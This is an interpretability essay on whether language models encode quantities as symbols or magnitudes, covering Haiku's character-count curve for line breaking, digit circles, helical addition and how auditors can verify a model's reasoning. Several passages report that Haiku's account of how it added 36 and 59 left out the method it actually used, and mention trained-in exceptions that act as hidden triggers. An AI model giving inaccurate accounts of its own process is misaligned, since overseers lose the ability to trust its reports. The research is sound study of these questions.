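At the end of the aluminum prompt, k is 50 and i is 42, so the score is cos 6°, or 0.99. If the line had only 10 characters, the score would be cos 70°, or 0.34. The score is highest when five characters remain, whatever the line width. If the model stored both counts along a single straight direction, their dot product would be proportional to i × k. That product rises with either count and doesn't peak at any particular difference between them, so a head could not use it to detect the margin.

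One boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters remain, because its output is about the same with 5 remaining as with 17. The model has several boundary heads in the same layer, each with a different rotation. Their outputs add up to a new curve in two dimensions that separates the possible numbers of remaining characters.

The 150 averages alone are only a list, like the readings of the Lucky Scrambled Thermometer. But one rotation aligns counts with widths across the whole range, a rule that depends on their order. A head that treated the counts as unrelated symbols would need a separate entry for each pair of count and width. The heads also meet Mallory's requirement that some computation use the structure.

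Late in the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word are represented along almost perpendicular directions, so a straight line can separate words that fit from words that don't. If we plot the room left on one axis and the length of the next word on the other, counting the space before each word, "tin" is at (8, 4) and "aluminum" is at (8, 9). The separating line runs between them, through the points where the two numbers are equal.

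Gurnee and colleagues found a boundary of this kind in the averaged activations and tested it on real text. When they compared a position where a newline belonged with one where it didn't, the boundary ranked the two correctly 91 per cent of the time. Some errors occurred because Haiku predicted a different next word. The model chooses between two options, as a symbolic program would, but it does so by comparing magnitudes.

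### Editing the count

To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers erased the count's subspace at one early layer. Predictions became much worse when the next token was a newline, but barely changed otherwise. Erasing a random subspace of the same size did not have this effect.

They also changed the count in the aluminum prompt. From the activation, they subtracted the average for the original count and added the average for another count:

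new activation = old activation − average for 42 + average for c

They did this for a range of values of c, at three early layers and the last two tokens. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. They had similar success editing the number of characters remaining.

Studying the mechanism also helped the researchers find inputs that disrupt it. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" as well as to newlines, probably because "@@" marks the start of a section in files that record changes to code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the newline prediction failed. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately from its original 0.79, but a few, such as ">>", "}}" and "||", had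 a large effect. Most of these looked like code or separators, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to lower the probability more. If the model did not use the curve, studying it would not have helped the researchers find these strings.

The researchers don't know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles a next word made of several tokens. They say their first attempts, which used only probes, failed because the model doesn't cleanly represent the quantities they were looking for. Haiku is very good at line breaking, and the task is easy to measure, so the method may work less well on vaguer quantities.

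### Looking for the curve in open models

Anthropic doesn't release Haiku's weights, so other researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) covers five model families on text wrapped at 150 characters. These are some of the results:

| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | R² of best linear probe | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
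| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| GPT-2 family | 12.3–19.7% | 0.363 | 6 |

In the stronger models, the average activations form smooth curves, mostly within three dimensions. GPT-2 does poorly at every size. Its largest version does much worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, which suggests that training data matters more than scale. The layers where probes work best come later than they did in Haiku. T-Tech's researchers made no interventions, so they did not test whether the models use the count.

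In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar helix-shaped representation of character count in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the model to bring this helix closer to an ideal shape, without rewarding correct newlines. The model's average line-break error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar studied other quantities in three models: bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. The representations formed clean curves when the model could compute the quantity from the current token. When it had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, they had more dimensions or no coherent shape. This is a little surprising, because a character count also depends on many positions.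 Editing the relevant subspace affected the output in every setting.

### Weber's law and the spacing of numbers

Written numbers are a harder case, because a model can handle "47" either as a quantity or as two digits. In people, judgements of quantity roughly follow Weber's law, which states that the smallest difference someone can notice is proportional to the size of what they are judging:

ΔS / S = k

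The constant k is called the Weber fraction. If it is 0.2, a person can just barely tell 10 from 12, and 100 from 120. We would expect this if the mind spaced quantities logarithmically, because log 12 − log 10 equals log 120 − log 100.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether language models space numbers logarithmically. The main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Cacioli put each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences, such as "The number 70 is a quantity", averaged the activations for each number, and measured the distance between each of the 325 pairs. Linear spacing would put 100 and 200 ten times as far apart as 10 and 20, while logarithmic spacing would make the two distances equal.

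Logarithmic spacing fitted better than linear spacing at all 16 layers in the second half of both models. At its best-fitting layers in Llama, it explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variation in distance, against 14 to 32 per cent for linear spacing. Durations and lengths gave similar results, as did a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Small numbers are much more common than large ones in text, and theories of efficient coding predict roughly logarithmic spacing for quantities distributed this way. Cacioli didn't change the training data, so this explanation is untested.

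The models' behaviour matched the geometry much less consistently. Cacioli asked them questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. Llama's accuracy rose from 75 per cent when the larger number was 1.05 times the smaller to 89 per cent when it was three times as large. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the numbers. When the numbers were written in digits, Mistral was right only half the time because it favoured one answer position. Yet its internal spacing of numbers was just as logarithmic as Llama's.

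Both models performed at chance when comparing durations and lengths. Those questions mixed units, and the models represented "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" differently, so they may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing quantities.

### Lines, digits and waves

Other researchers have reached a different conclusion about how the same models encode numbers. Fangwei Zhu and colleagues found that linear probes could estimate a number's value, and concluded that the encoding was linear. Cacioli replies that a linear probe can also do well on a logarithmic encoding, because any short stretch of a logarithmic curve is nearly straight.

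The disagreement with *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) is harder to resolve. The paper examines the errors that language models make in addition. If a model added noisy magnitudes, it should sometimes answer 831 or 834 for 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833. Language models are more likely to give answers such as 633 or 823, with one wrong digit. In Llama 3 8B, about 80 per cent of errors on sums of this kind affected a single digit, often not the last.

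Levy and Geva probed for each digit of a number separately, mapping it to an angle on a circle. The ten digits are spaced 36° apart, so 9 is next to 0. They reconstructed whole numbers up to 2,000 from these angles with an accuracy of 0.91 in Llama and 0.92 in Mistral. Accuracy rarely exceeded 0.2 when the probes used the digits of most other bases, and a probe that placed the whole number on one circle was right less than 1 per cent of the time.

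The researchers also edited the circles in Llama. Rotating a digit by 180° should add 5 to it and drop any carry, so rotating the tens digit of 375 should give 325. When they did this to x in the prompt "x + 0 =", the model gave exactly the predicted answer in 10 to 15 per cent of cases and a close one in about half. An equivalent linear edit produced the predicted answer in less than 1 per cent of cases. The circles therefore affect the output, but the model probably has other information about the number too.

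Cacioli's results don't rule out such circles, and a model could easily have both them and a logarithmic code. The number of digits explained much less of the distance between numbers than their logarithms did, but that is little evidence about whether the model encodes which digits a number contains. Of the 17 numbers above 9 in Cacioli's set, every one except the number 15 ends in zero, so a circle for the last digit would hardly have shown up.

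Sine waves give a more general description of how models represent numbers. If we line up the vectors for 0, 1, 2 and so on, parts of them rise and fall at regular intervals. A wave that repeats every two numbers separates odd from even, and one that repeats every ten follows the last digit. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports wave-like patterns in the starting vectors of most of the models it covers. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues followed these waves through the layers of six models processing ordinary text. Probes based on sine waves identified the number with more than 90 per cent accuracy in most cases. The researchers also found that making the waves cleaner could reduce a model's arithmetic errors.

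The pattern also appears when numbers are split into several tokens. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes a circular layout of digits in the deeper layers of a Gemma model that tokenizes numbers one digit at a time.

A set of digit circles is a mixed case, like Maley's binary voltages, because it represents the whole number digitally while its representation of each digit may be analog. The angle for a digit is a magnitude in the same sense as the angle of a clock hand, which also returns to its starting point.

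### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined several circles with a straight line. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They proposed that each model represents a number a as

activation = C × ( a, cos(360°·a/T), sin(360°·a/T), … )

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix that places these nine values in the residual stream. A line plus a single circle would make an ordinary helix, so they call the result a generalised helix.

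The models can add numbers on such a helix by adding angles, an algorithm called the Clock. Take 7 + 5 on the circle with period 10, where each unit is 36°. The number 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°, which add up to 432°. Subtracting a full turn of 360° leaves 72°, the position of 2. This gives the last digit of 12 but not the ten.

The activations contain the cosine and sine of each angle, not the angle itself. A network could still add the angles by multiplying:

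cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b

For 252° and 180°, these give (−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31 and (−0.95)(−1) + (−0.31)(0) = 0.95, the cosine and sine of 72°.

The circle with period 100 can supply the missing ten. On it, 7 is at 25.2° and 5 is at 18°, and their sum, 43.2°, stands for 12. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so an error of 2° would give the wrong answer. On the circle with period 10, only an error of more than 18° would change the last digit. Together, the circles can give the approximate size of the answer and its exact last digit. Claude 3.5 Haiku also combines an approximate and an exact route for addition. Levy and Geva suggest that resistance to noise could explain why models represent digits.

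To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran them on a sum a′ + b and replaced the activation for a′ with the fitted helix for a. This raised the score for the answer to a + b by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activation for a. A polynomial with nine terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the order matters. Erasing the helix from the activation did roughly as much damage as erasing the whole activation.

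Kantamneni and Tegmark also located the main steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into scores for the answer. But the researchers could not find the multiplications that the formulas require, and the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama. A general-purpose fit that assumed no shape worked better than the helix for dividing by five, multiplying by 1.5 and solving simple equations. The models seem to use rotation for addition, but it may be only one of several methods.

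### Whether models use the geometry

Much of this geometry might be a by-product of word statistics. People mention neighbouring months together more often than distant ones, so a network that learns which words occur together may arrange the months in a circle without using the circle to calculate.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove that if the rate at which two months occur together depends only on the time between them, word vectors trained on these statistics will vary as sines and cosines of the time of year. The strongest sine and cosine pair traces a circle. A sequence with two ends, such as years of history, gives a rippled curve. They found both shapes in simple word vectors trained on Wikipedia, and very similar ones in a large language model. Learning these word vectors involves no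 calendar arithmetic, so a circle of months is weak evidence that a model calculates with months.

Waves in number vectors have similar origins. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number appears in text. They then trained a transformer and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on the same data. Linear probes read the last digit well from the transformer's vectors but could not read it from the LSTM's, even though the LSTM had a stronger wave of period 10. A wave of period 10 means only that the average vectors for numbers with different last digits, such as 3 and 4, differ. The vectors in each group may be so scattered that the groups overlap.

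Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn according to how common each number was. The transformer's waves stayed the same, but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. Some of the geometry therefore reflects only how common each number is in the text.

Cacioli's intervention on Llama supports the objection, because it had almost no measurable effect in the layers where the logarithmic pattern was clearest. For questions about larger and smaller quantities, Cacioli moved the model's activations along the direction that best predicted a number's logarithm. At layer 5, where the pattern was fairly weak, this changed the probability of the answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as moving along a random direction. At layer 23, where the pattern was strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random direction.

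This is good evidence that researchers can't judge how much a model uses a pattern by how clear the pattern is, but weaker evidence that Llama ignores the pattern at layer 23. The effects were small even at layer 5, and in Mistral the ratios for the early and late layers were closer, at 2.9 and 2.3. Cacioli found the direction by fitting 4,096 weights to 26 numbers, so many other directions would have fitted equally well. The edit also moved activations in a straight line, which might miss a curved code. If Llama has already compared the two numbers by layer 23, changing one of them there would be too late to affect the comparison.

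*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of an edit can depend on the path it takes. In questions about days of the week, the researchers moved Llama 3.1 8B's activation from one day to another in 50 steps. When they followed the curve through the days, the most likely answer passed through each day in turn, but when they took a straight line, it jumped between days that weren't neighbours. They found the same contrast for months, letters and ages. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the average of a model's numerical predictions, which also lies on a curve. However, Wurgaft's team worked near the end of the model, where activations largely determine the output, so their results are weaker evidence that earlier layers calculate with the curve.

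Todd and colleagues tested the point more directly with questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Llama-3.1-8B answered 36.3 per cent of them correctly. Training it only to sharpen its circles for the numbers in the question raised its accuracy to 73.3 per cent. But when they copied the sharpened circles into the original model, its accuracy was only 37.3 per cent. Sharper circles were therefore not enough to produce the improvement, and the training must have changed something else that the model needed, perhaps including how later layers read the circles.

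The objection is much weaker against the line-breaking study. Word statistics can give the model a vector for "June", but no word means "42 characters into this line", so the model has to compute that state from the tokens in its context. Erasing the state damages newline predictions in particular, and replacing it with the state for another count changes where the line breaks. These edits would also work if the model had 150 unrelated symbols for the counts, but the rotation in the boundary heads shows that the model uses their order.

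Text statistics may still explain why the curve forms, since a model learns to count characters only if its training data contains wrapped lines. Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines. Erasing the subspace for the count made no difference early in training, but did more and more damage as the curve took shape.

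## Mechanisms that are both, and whether the question has one answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the sum and looks magnitude-like, while the other works out the last digit and looks symbol-like. So we can't say that the model uses just one kind of representation, even for a single sum. Some states are even harder to classify, because two accurate descriptions of the same state suggest different formats.

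### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues studied the sum 36 + 59 with the method they used on the Dallas prompt. To learn what each feature responds to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded the feature's strength at the equals sign. The main steps were:

| Step | Rough path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number | it is near 57 | it ends in 9 |
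| Combine two numbers | about 36 plus about 60 | one ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Describe the sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The rough estimate is 3 too low, but numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum gives the right answer.

The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in lists of academic references. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before its first volume, so the model can predict the last digit of the date by adding 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

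The researchers also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and its first step matches the last-digit path. But the researchers found the same features for this prompt as before, and those features estimated the size of the whole sum instead of carrying and adding tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add in a separate way. Their method misses some of the computation, so the model might also carry somewhere, but the two paths can produce the answer without carrying.

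Beckmann and Queloz think such parallel mechanisms make language models' understanding radically different from people's. But people can also estimate a sum and check its last digit. It may be more unusual that the model's explanation leaves out one of the methods it used.

### Classifying the two paths

By Maley's definition, the rough path is analog if some magnitude in the activations rises or falls steadily with the size of the sum. A single feature for "near 92" does not qualify, because its strength falls on both sides of 92. A family of such features with overlapping ranges could qualify, because different features would become active in order as the sum grew. Lindsey and colleagues did not map the whole family, so classifying the path as analog rests partly on the similar features that Haiku uses to count characters.

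A slide rule combines any two numbers by adding lengths. The model's feature for "about 36 plus about 60" looks more like one entry in a table. The rough path may therefore represent numbers as magnitudes but combine them by looking up the result.

The last-digit path is not an analog representation of the sum, because it doesn't preserve order: when a sum rises from 89 to 90, its last digit falls from 9 to 0. It is less clear how the path represents the digit itself. It could be a table with 55 entries, one for each unordered pair of digits, or a rotation of the kind that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed for other models. A tool that looks for separate features could give the same list in both cases.

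Other models besides Haiku also have codes for last digits. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied attention heads that map an item to the next one in its sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". They found that "mod 10" features, which depend on a number's remainder after division by ten, underlie this behaviour in models of different designs and sizes.

The degree measures of Lee and colleagues show how much depends on the digits. Suppose a simplified code represents each number from 0 to 99 by its ten (0–9, 10–19 and so on) and its last digit. The ten is a magnitude, and the last digit is either an arbitrary label or a position on a circle. The scores are:

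| Code | Mirroring | Purity | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten alone | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| The last digit alone, as a label | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both, with the digit as a label | 1 | 10/20 | 10 |
| Both, with the digit as a position on a circle | 1 | 1 | 100 |

In the third row, the ten sizes are the structural profiles and the ten labels are the nominal profiles. In the fourth row, the rule also uses the positions of the digits, so each of the 100 numbers has its own structural profile. Lee and colleagues don't require the order to run from less to more. They also count a photograph's colours as analog, although no hue is greater than another.

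The same code can therefore be half pure or perfectly pure, depending on whether the model uses the order of the digits. We also cannot combine the three scores into a verdict, because Lee and colleagues deny there is an objective way to weigh them against each other.

Small systems are especially hard to classify. Lee and colleagues imagine trail signs with arrows of three lengths, where longer arrows mean greater distances. People could read the signs using a rule about length or a list of three meanings, but Lee and colleagues think most people would use the list because it is so short. A model might also easily learn to store a table for ten digits.

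### One state, two descriptions

Haiku's character count is a harder case because the ten features and the curve both accurately describe the same state. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "duality" of features and geometry.

A simplified example shows how to translate between the two. Suppose that one feature is strongest at 45 characters and its neighbour at 55, and that their strengths are 0.7 and 0.3. The count is then

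0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 55 = 48

We could say that the model has two active features with these strengths, or that its state lies three-tenths of the way from one point to the next. Each statement implies the other. In the real model the match is close but not perfect, because the curve rebuilt from the ten features has slight kinks near each feature's direction, as a curve drawn through a few fixed points might.

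Gurnee and colleagues also describe the count as a six-dimensional subspace and as the outputs of 150 probes, one for each count. They chose among the four descriptions by task, using the features to find the mechanism, the subspace to edit it, the curve to explain how the model builds and compares counts, and the probes to analyse the weights of individual attention heads. They could draw the curve only because they already knew the quantity was a count. For a more complex concept, researchers might have a list of features without knowing which curve or surface the features cover.

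This makes the choice look like a matter of convenience. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain more precisely how two different descriptions can both be accurate. Their example is a circuit with four inputs, which compares one pair, compares the other pair, and checks whether the two results agree. We can describe it in two ways:

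- **In two stages.** B₁ is whether the first pair matches, and B₂ is whether the second pair matches. The output is whether B₁ equals B₂.
- **In one stage.** D₁ is whether the first pair matches, and D₂ is the final answer, computed from all four inputs at once. The output is a copy of D₂.

The values in each description determine those in the other, because B₂ is true exactly when D₁ and D₂ agree. But the descriptions differ in what counts as a single change, so choosing one also means choosing which interventions to treat as basic. Changing B₁ alone reverses the output. Changing D₁ alone doesn't affect the output, and in the two-stage description it amounts to changing B₁ and B₂ together.

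For the character count, the feature and geometric descriptions differ in states that the model doesn't normally produce. A list of features allows any combination, such as the feature for about 45 characters together with the one for about 120. That combination does not lie between neighbouring points on the curve, so the geometric description gives no clear count for it. If researchers created this state and the model acted as though the line had two lengths at once, that would be a reason to think later layers read the features separately.

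The attention heads that detect the end of a line depend on the order of the features, so that order is a fact about the model whichever description researchers choose.

A state can also be analog at one level of detail and symbolic at a coarser one. Geiger and colleagues build a small neural network that runs the two-stage circuit. It compares inputs x₁ and x₂ with two units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

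h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

With inputs of 7 and 4, these units would output 3 and 0, which gives both the size and the direction of the difference. The two outputs are equal only when the inputs are equal, and the circuit uses only this fact. The units can therefore be correctly described as measuring a difference or as testing for equality, though only the second, coarser description looks like logic.

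### How a flexible mapping can fit any algorithm

Training doesn't specify what a network's states stand for, so researchers have to propose a mapping from its activations to the variables of an algorithm, and more than one mapping may fit. Philosophers have long faced this problem with physical computers. Some early accounts held that a system runs a program if its states can be paired with the program's states so that the two change in step. Critics argued that by this standard almost anything runs almost any program.

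David Chalmers replied that the causal relations between a system's parts must match those in the program. Geiger and colleagues develop this idea with the theory of causal abstraction, which says that an algorithm describes a network correctly if interventions on the two have matching effects:

translation of (the network after an edit) = the algorithm after the translated edit

This has to hold for a whole range of edits, so it is a much stronger requirement than matching answers between the network and the algorithm. The experiments that copied activations from one prompt into another tested a limited version of it.

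But the test is only as strict as the mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be as complex as one likes, any algorithm for a task fits any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- At every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
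- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

If an activation identifies the whole input, a mapping can in effect recover that input, run the algorithm itself, and produce a new activation that makes the network give the required answer. The mapping then performs the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network. For addition, this means that some mapping probably exists under which Haiku did carry the one.

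Sutter and colleagues also tested how easy such mappings are to find. They used sentences like "Ann and Joe found a map, and Joe gave it to", where the next word should be "Ann". The proposed algorithm chooses a name based on the order in which the names appear. With a small neural network as the mapping, this algorithm fitted language models with random weights, and the models gave the predicted answer after every edit. These models were untrained, so they couldn't have learned the algorithm.

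Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear mappings. These fitted well only late in training, around when the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings. Sometimes even a linear mapping scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have supplied part of the solution. Requiring linearity also assumes how the model stores information, which is part of what researchers want to find out. It doesn't guarantee a single answer either, since Grant and colleagues found linear mappings from one small network to two different counting programs.

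The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists but not that it works on new inputs, so it is less damaging than it sounds. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible mapping on names not used to fit it, it mostly failed, apparently because it had learned about particular names and not about the order of names in general. McCoy's tests with withheld pairs of fillers and roles protect against the same kind of error.

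### How far downstream use settles the matter

One could reply that a mapping is correct only if later layers use the state as the mapping implies. Katz holds that whether a system is analog depends partly on its user, and Geiger and colleagues hold that what a state represents depends partly on its causes and effects. This requirement rules out many contrived mappings. An attention head multiplies activations by fixed matrices and compares the results with dot products, so it cannot first run an eight-layer neural network to find out whether the model has carried a one. The head that compares the character count with the line width needs only a rotation, which a fixed matrix can perform.

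However, researchers have to look at the particular components that read a state. Showing that an edit changes the output as predicted isn't enough, because the flexible mappings passed that test. Examining the components takes much more work, and researchers have done it thoroughly for only a few behaviours.

Several components can also use the same state in different ways. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku completes with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing "9", but they also feed into the multiplication by 3 that gives the right answer. Similarly, one attention head might use a count's position on a curve while another component checks only whether the count is above 100. The count would be a magnitude for the head and close to a yes-or-no symbol for the other component, so a single label for the state would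 misdescribe one of these uses.

It is also unclear how much of the network to count as the user of a state. All the later layers together can perform a much more complicated operation than a single head can, and could perhaps decode a state that no single head could. Even to say what one head does with a state, we have to interpret the head's output, which depends on what later layers do with it. For line breaking, this chain ends in a newline, and everyone agrees on what a newline is. The chain would be harder to follow if it ended in a judgement about whether a letter sounds friendly.

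Finally, how a model uses a quantity may not show whether it follows a rule or a list, since a long enough list can imitate any rule over a limited range. The best evidence for a rule is that it is much simpler than the list, as with the rotation that lines up character counts with line widths. For ten digits, the list is short, so this evidence is weaker. Geiger and colleagues suggest approaching such questions through generalisation and prediction. Researchers could fit a mapping to some values of a quantity and then predict the effects of edits to other values. If the predictions held, a rule would be the better explanation.

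Whether a model uses symbols or magnitudes can have a definite answer, but only once we specify the quantity, the layer and the component that reads the quantity. We shouldn't expect a definite answer for "how Haiku adds" or for a whole model.

### Three views of format in language models

Mallory thinks a language model uses several representational formats, so it is a mistake to look for just one. Natural language also has more than one, since it combines words that refer to things with sentences that can be true or false, and the nervous system seems to use several too. In a transformer, Mallory counts both directions in activation space and distances between activations as vehicles of representation. Some representations are nominal, meaning their structure has no meaningful relation to what they stand for, as with some ways of numbering tokens. Others are analog or structural.

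This view fits the evidence from addition and binding, where models combine symbol-like and magnitude-like signals. The main difficulty is that almost any finding about a model's internals would be consistent with a model using several formats. To make the view informative, researchers would have to predict which format a model uses for which job.

**A synthesis.** Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, does offer a prediction of this kind. Grammar is mostly discrete, since an English verb is either singular or plural, while word meanings shade into each other, as "fast" and "swift" do. If models adapt to language, they should handle grammar in a more symbol-like way than word meaning. Neural networks can do both because of functions such as the sigmoid:

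output = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

When the input x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0.50 to 0.73. When x rises from 8 to 9, the output stays close to 1. The same unit can therefore pass on a graded quantity or act almost like a switch, depending on its input.

Boleda reviews evidence that networks use this flexibility. In one translation system, changing a single unit turned a French verb from the past tense to the present. In the language model BERT, one attention head links words such as "its" to the noun they refer to, even when several words come between them. The evidence is mixed. Many units respond to several unrelated things, and when researchers disable the heads that normally perform a task, other heads can partly take over. Boleda replies that the models could have spread everything across many units but did not.

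It is hard to say what counts as symbol-like. Boleda calls processing "near-discrete" if a small part of the network has an interpretable causal role in handling one piece of linguistic information, and admits that this definition is fuzzy. It tests whether a function is localized. The heads that compare character counts are also a small part of the network with an interpretable role, but they compare magnitudes. A unit that controls tense is stronger evidence for symbols if setting it to intermediate values makes the model choose one tense or the other than if those values have graded effects.

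Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues that human language needs a format with more structure than a list, but that the design of a transformer's residual stream supports at best a list. Klein defines a format by the operations it supports and by what stays the same under them. A set is sublinear because its members have no order, so sorting it makes no sense. A list is linear because it has one order. Trees and graphs are supralinear because they have more structure than that. In "the dogs near the cat bark", for instance, "cat" is next to "bark" in the list of words, but a grammatical tree connects "bark" with "dogs".

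Klein doesn't deny that models represent grammar. A photograph of a graph carries the same information as the graph, but a program can't follow the connections in the photograph as it could in a graph data structure. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, summarise Klein's position as saying that models can represent complex structures in formats that are "remarkably simple compared to our own". The distinction between simple and complex formats is separate from the one between symbols and magnitudes, because a simple format such as a list can contain either.

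Klein considers only very simple models, takes examples from OpenAI's first GPT, and calls the paper an unfinished draft whose general argument still stands. The argument itself also has a difficulty. Klein accepts that programmers can build complex formats out of simple ones, such as a graph from tables of nodes and connections, and that the result is a real graph if it supports the right operations. A transformer might likewise build complex formats out of a list.

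McCoy's experiments provide evidence on both sides. Roles based on word order succeeded, as we would expect if the model stores a list. But GPT-OSS-20b also responded correctly to most edits that moved a relative clause from object to subject. By Klein's own definition, such an operation is evidence of a supralinear format, whether or not the model builds it from something simpler.

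## Checking a model's reasoning when its states are symbol-like or magnitude-like

An auditor who wants to verify how a model reached an answer needs a view about the format of its internal states. The argument for this has two premises:

1. To verify a model's reasoning is to compare its internal states with those of a hypothesised procedure.
2. What counts as a match depends on the format of the internal states.

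Both premises hold, with limits. Many audits don't need to verify the model's reasoning, and an auditor can start by guessing whether the model's states are symbol-like or magnitude-like, then test that guess with the same experiments used to check the reasoning.

### A correct answer and a correctly described process

One objection to the first premise is that checking a model's outputs is enough. If a model states that 8,633 = 89 × 97, anyone can check this by multiplying. If it writes a proof in a formal language, a proof-checking program can confirm that each line follows from earlier ones. A proof that passes establishes the theorem however the model found it, so nobody needs to inspect the model's activations.

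The objection is right for questions like these. But a checked proof shows only that the written steps are valid, and the model may have found the theorem in another way. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the right answer to 36 + 59 and described a valid method, but left out how it had estimated the size of the sum. Such omissions matter when an auditor needs to know how the model reached its answer. A bank may need to know whether a model rejected a loan because of the applicant's income or their surname, and a sound argument based on income does not show which one the model used.

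Knowing the process also helps to predict behaviour on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues point out that we observe only a small sample of a system's behaviour. They imagine a child who sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or differ in both. A child who compares the items in each pair, then compares the results, should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, while a child with the same score who has learned something specific to faces might not. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which finding the variables of such a process inside language models helped to predict whether the models could handle variants of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

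### Why a match depends on the format

Suppose a model has to total an invoice for six items at £7 each, plus £5 for delivery. The proposed procedure multiplies 7 by 6 to get 42, then adds 5 to get 47. If the model stores the product as a symbol, the auditor can check whether its state stands for 42. If it stores the product as a magnitude, the state might correspond to 41.6, and the auditor has to decide whether that is close enough. It probably is if the model only has to determine whether the bill exceeds £100, but it may not be if several more steps follow.

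Even if every match between activations is approximate, the gaps between symbols determine how much error to allow when checking a symbol-like state. For example, a vector that is much closer to the one for 42 than to any other symbol's vector can count as 42. A magnitude has no such gaps, so the allowable error has to depend on how the rest of the model uses it.

An auditor can test a proposed procedure by editing a state and checking only whether the output changes as the procedure predicts. Sutter and colleagues showed that this test is uninformative if the mapping from activations to variables can be arbitrarily complex. Where a computation appears to happen can also depend on the mapping. In a small network that compared pairs of items, linear mappings fitted the proposed algorithms more easily at the first layer than at later ones, but this difference disappeared with more powerful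 mappings.

The theorem shows that auditors must assume something about how a model encodes information, but not that they must choose between symbols and magnitudes, since a linear encoding can hold either. The need to set a tolerance is the stronger reason for the second premise.

A network may nearly follow a simple algorithm but give the wrong output for one pair of inputs. We could say that it runs the simple algorithm and makes an error, or that it perfectly runs a slightly different algorithm with an exception built in. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the first description may explain more, partly because simpler algorithms tend to make better predictions. An auditor should be slower to accept that description, because the apparent error could be an exception that someone trained into the model, such as a special response to one customer's name.

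### When the expected states are present but unused

Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for a state to represent a property in a task. The state has to carry information about the property, the system has to use that information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. A probe tests only the first condition.

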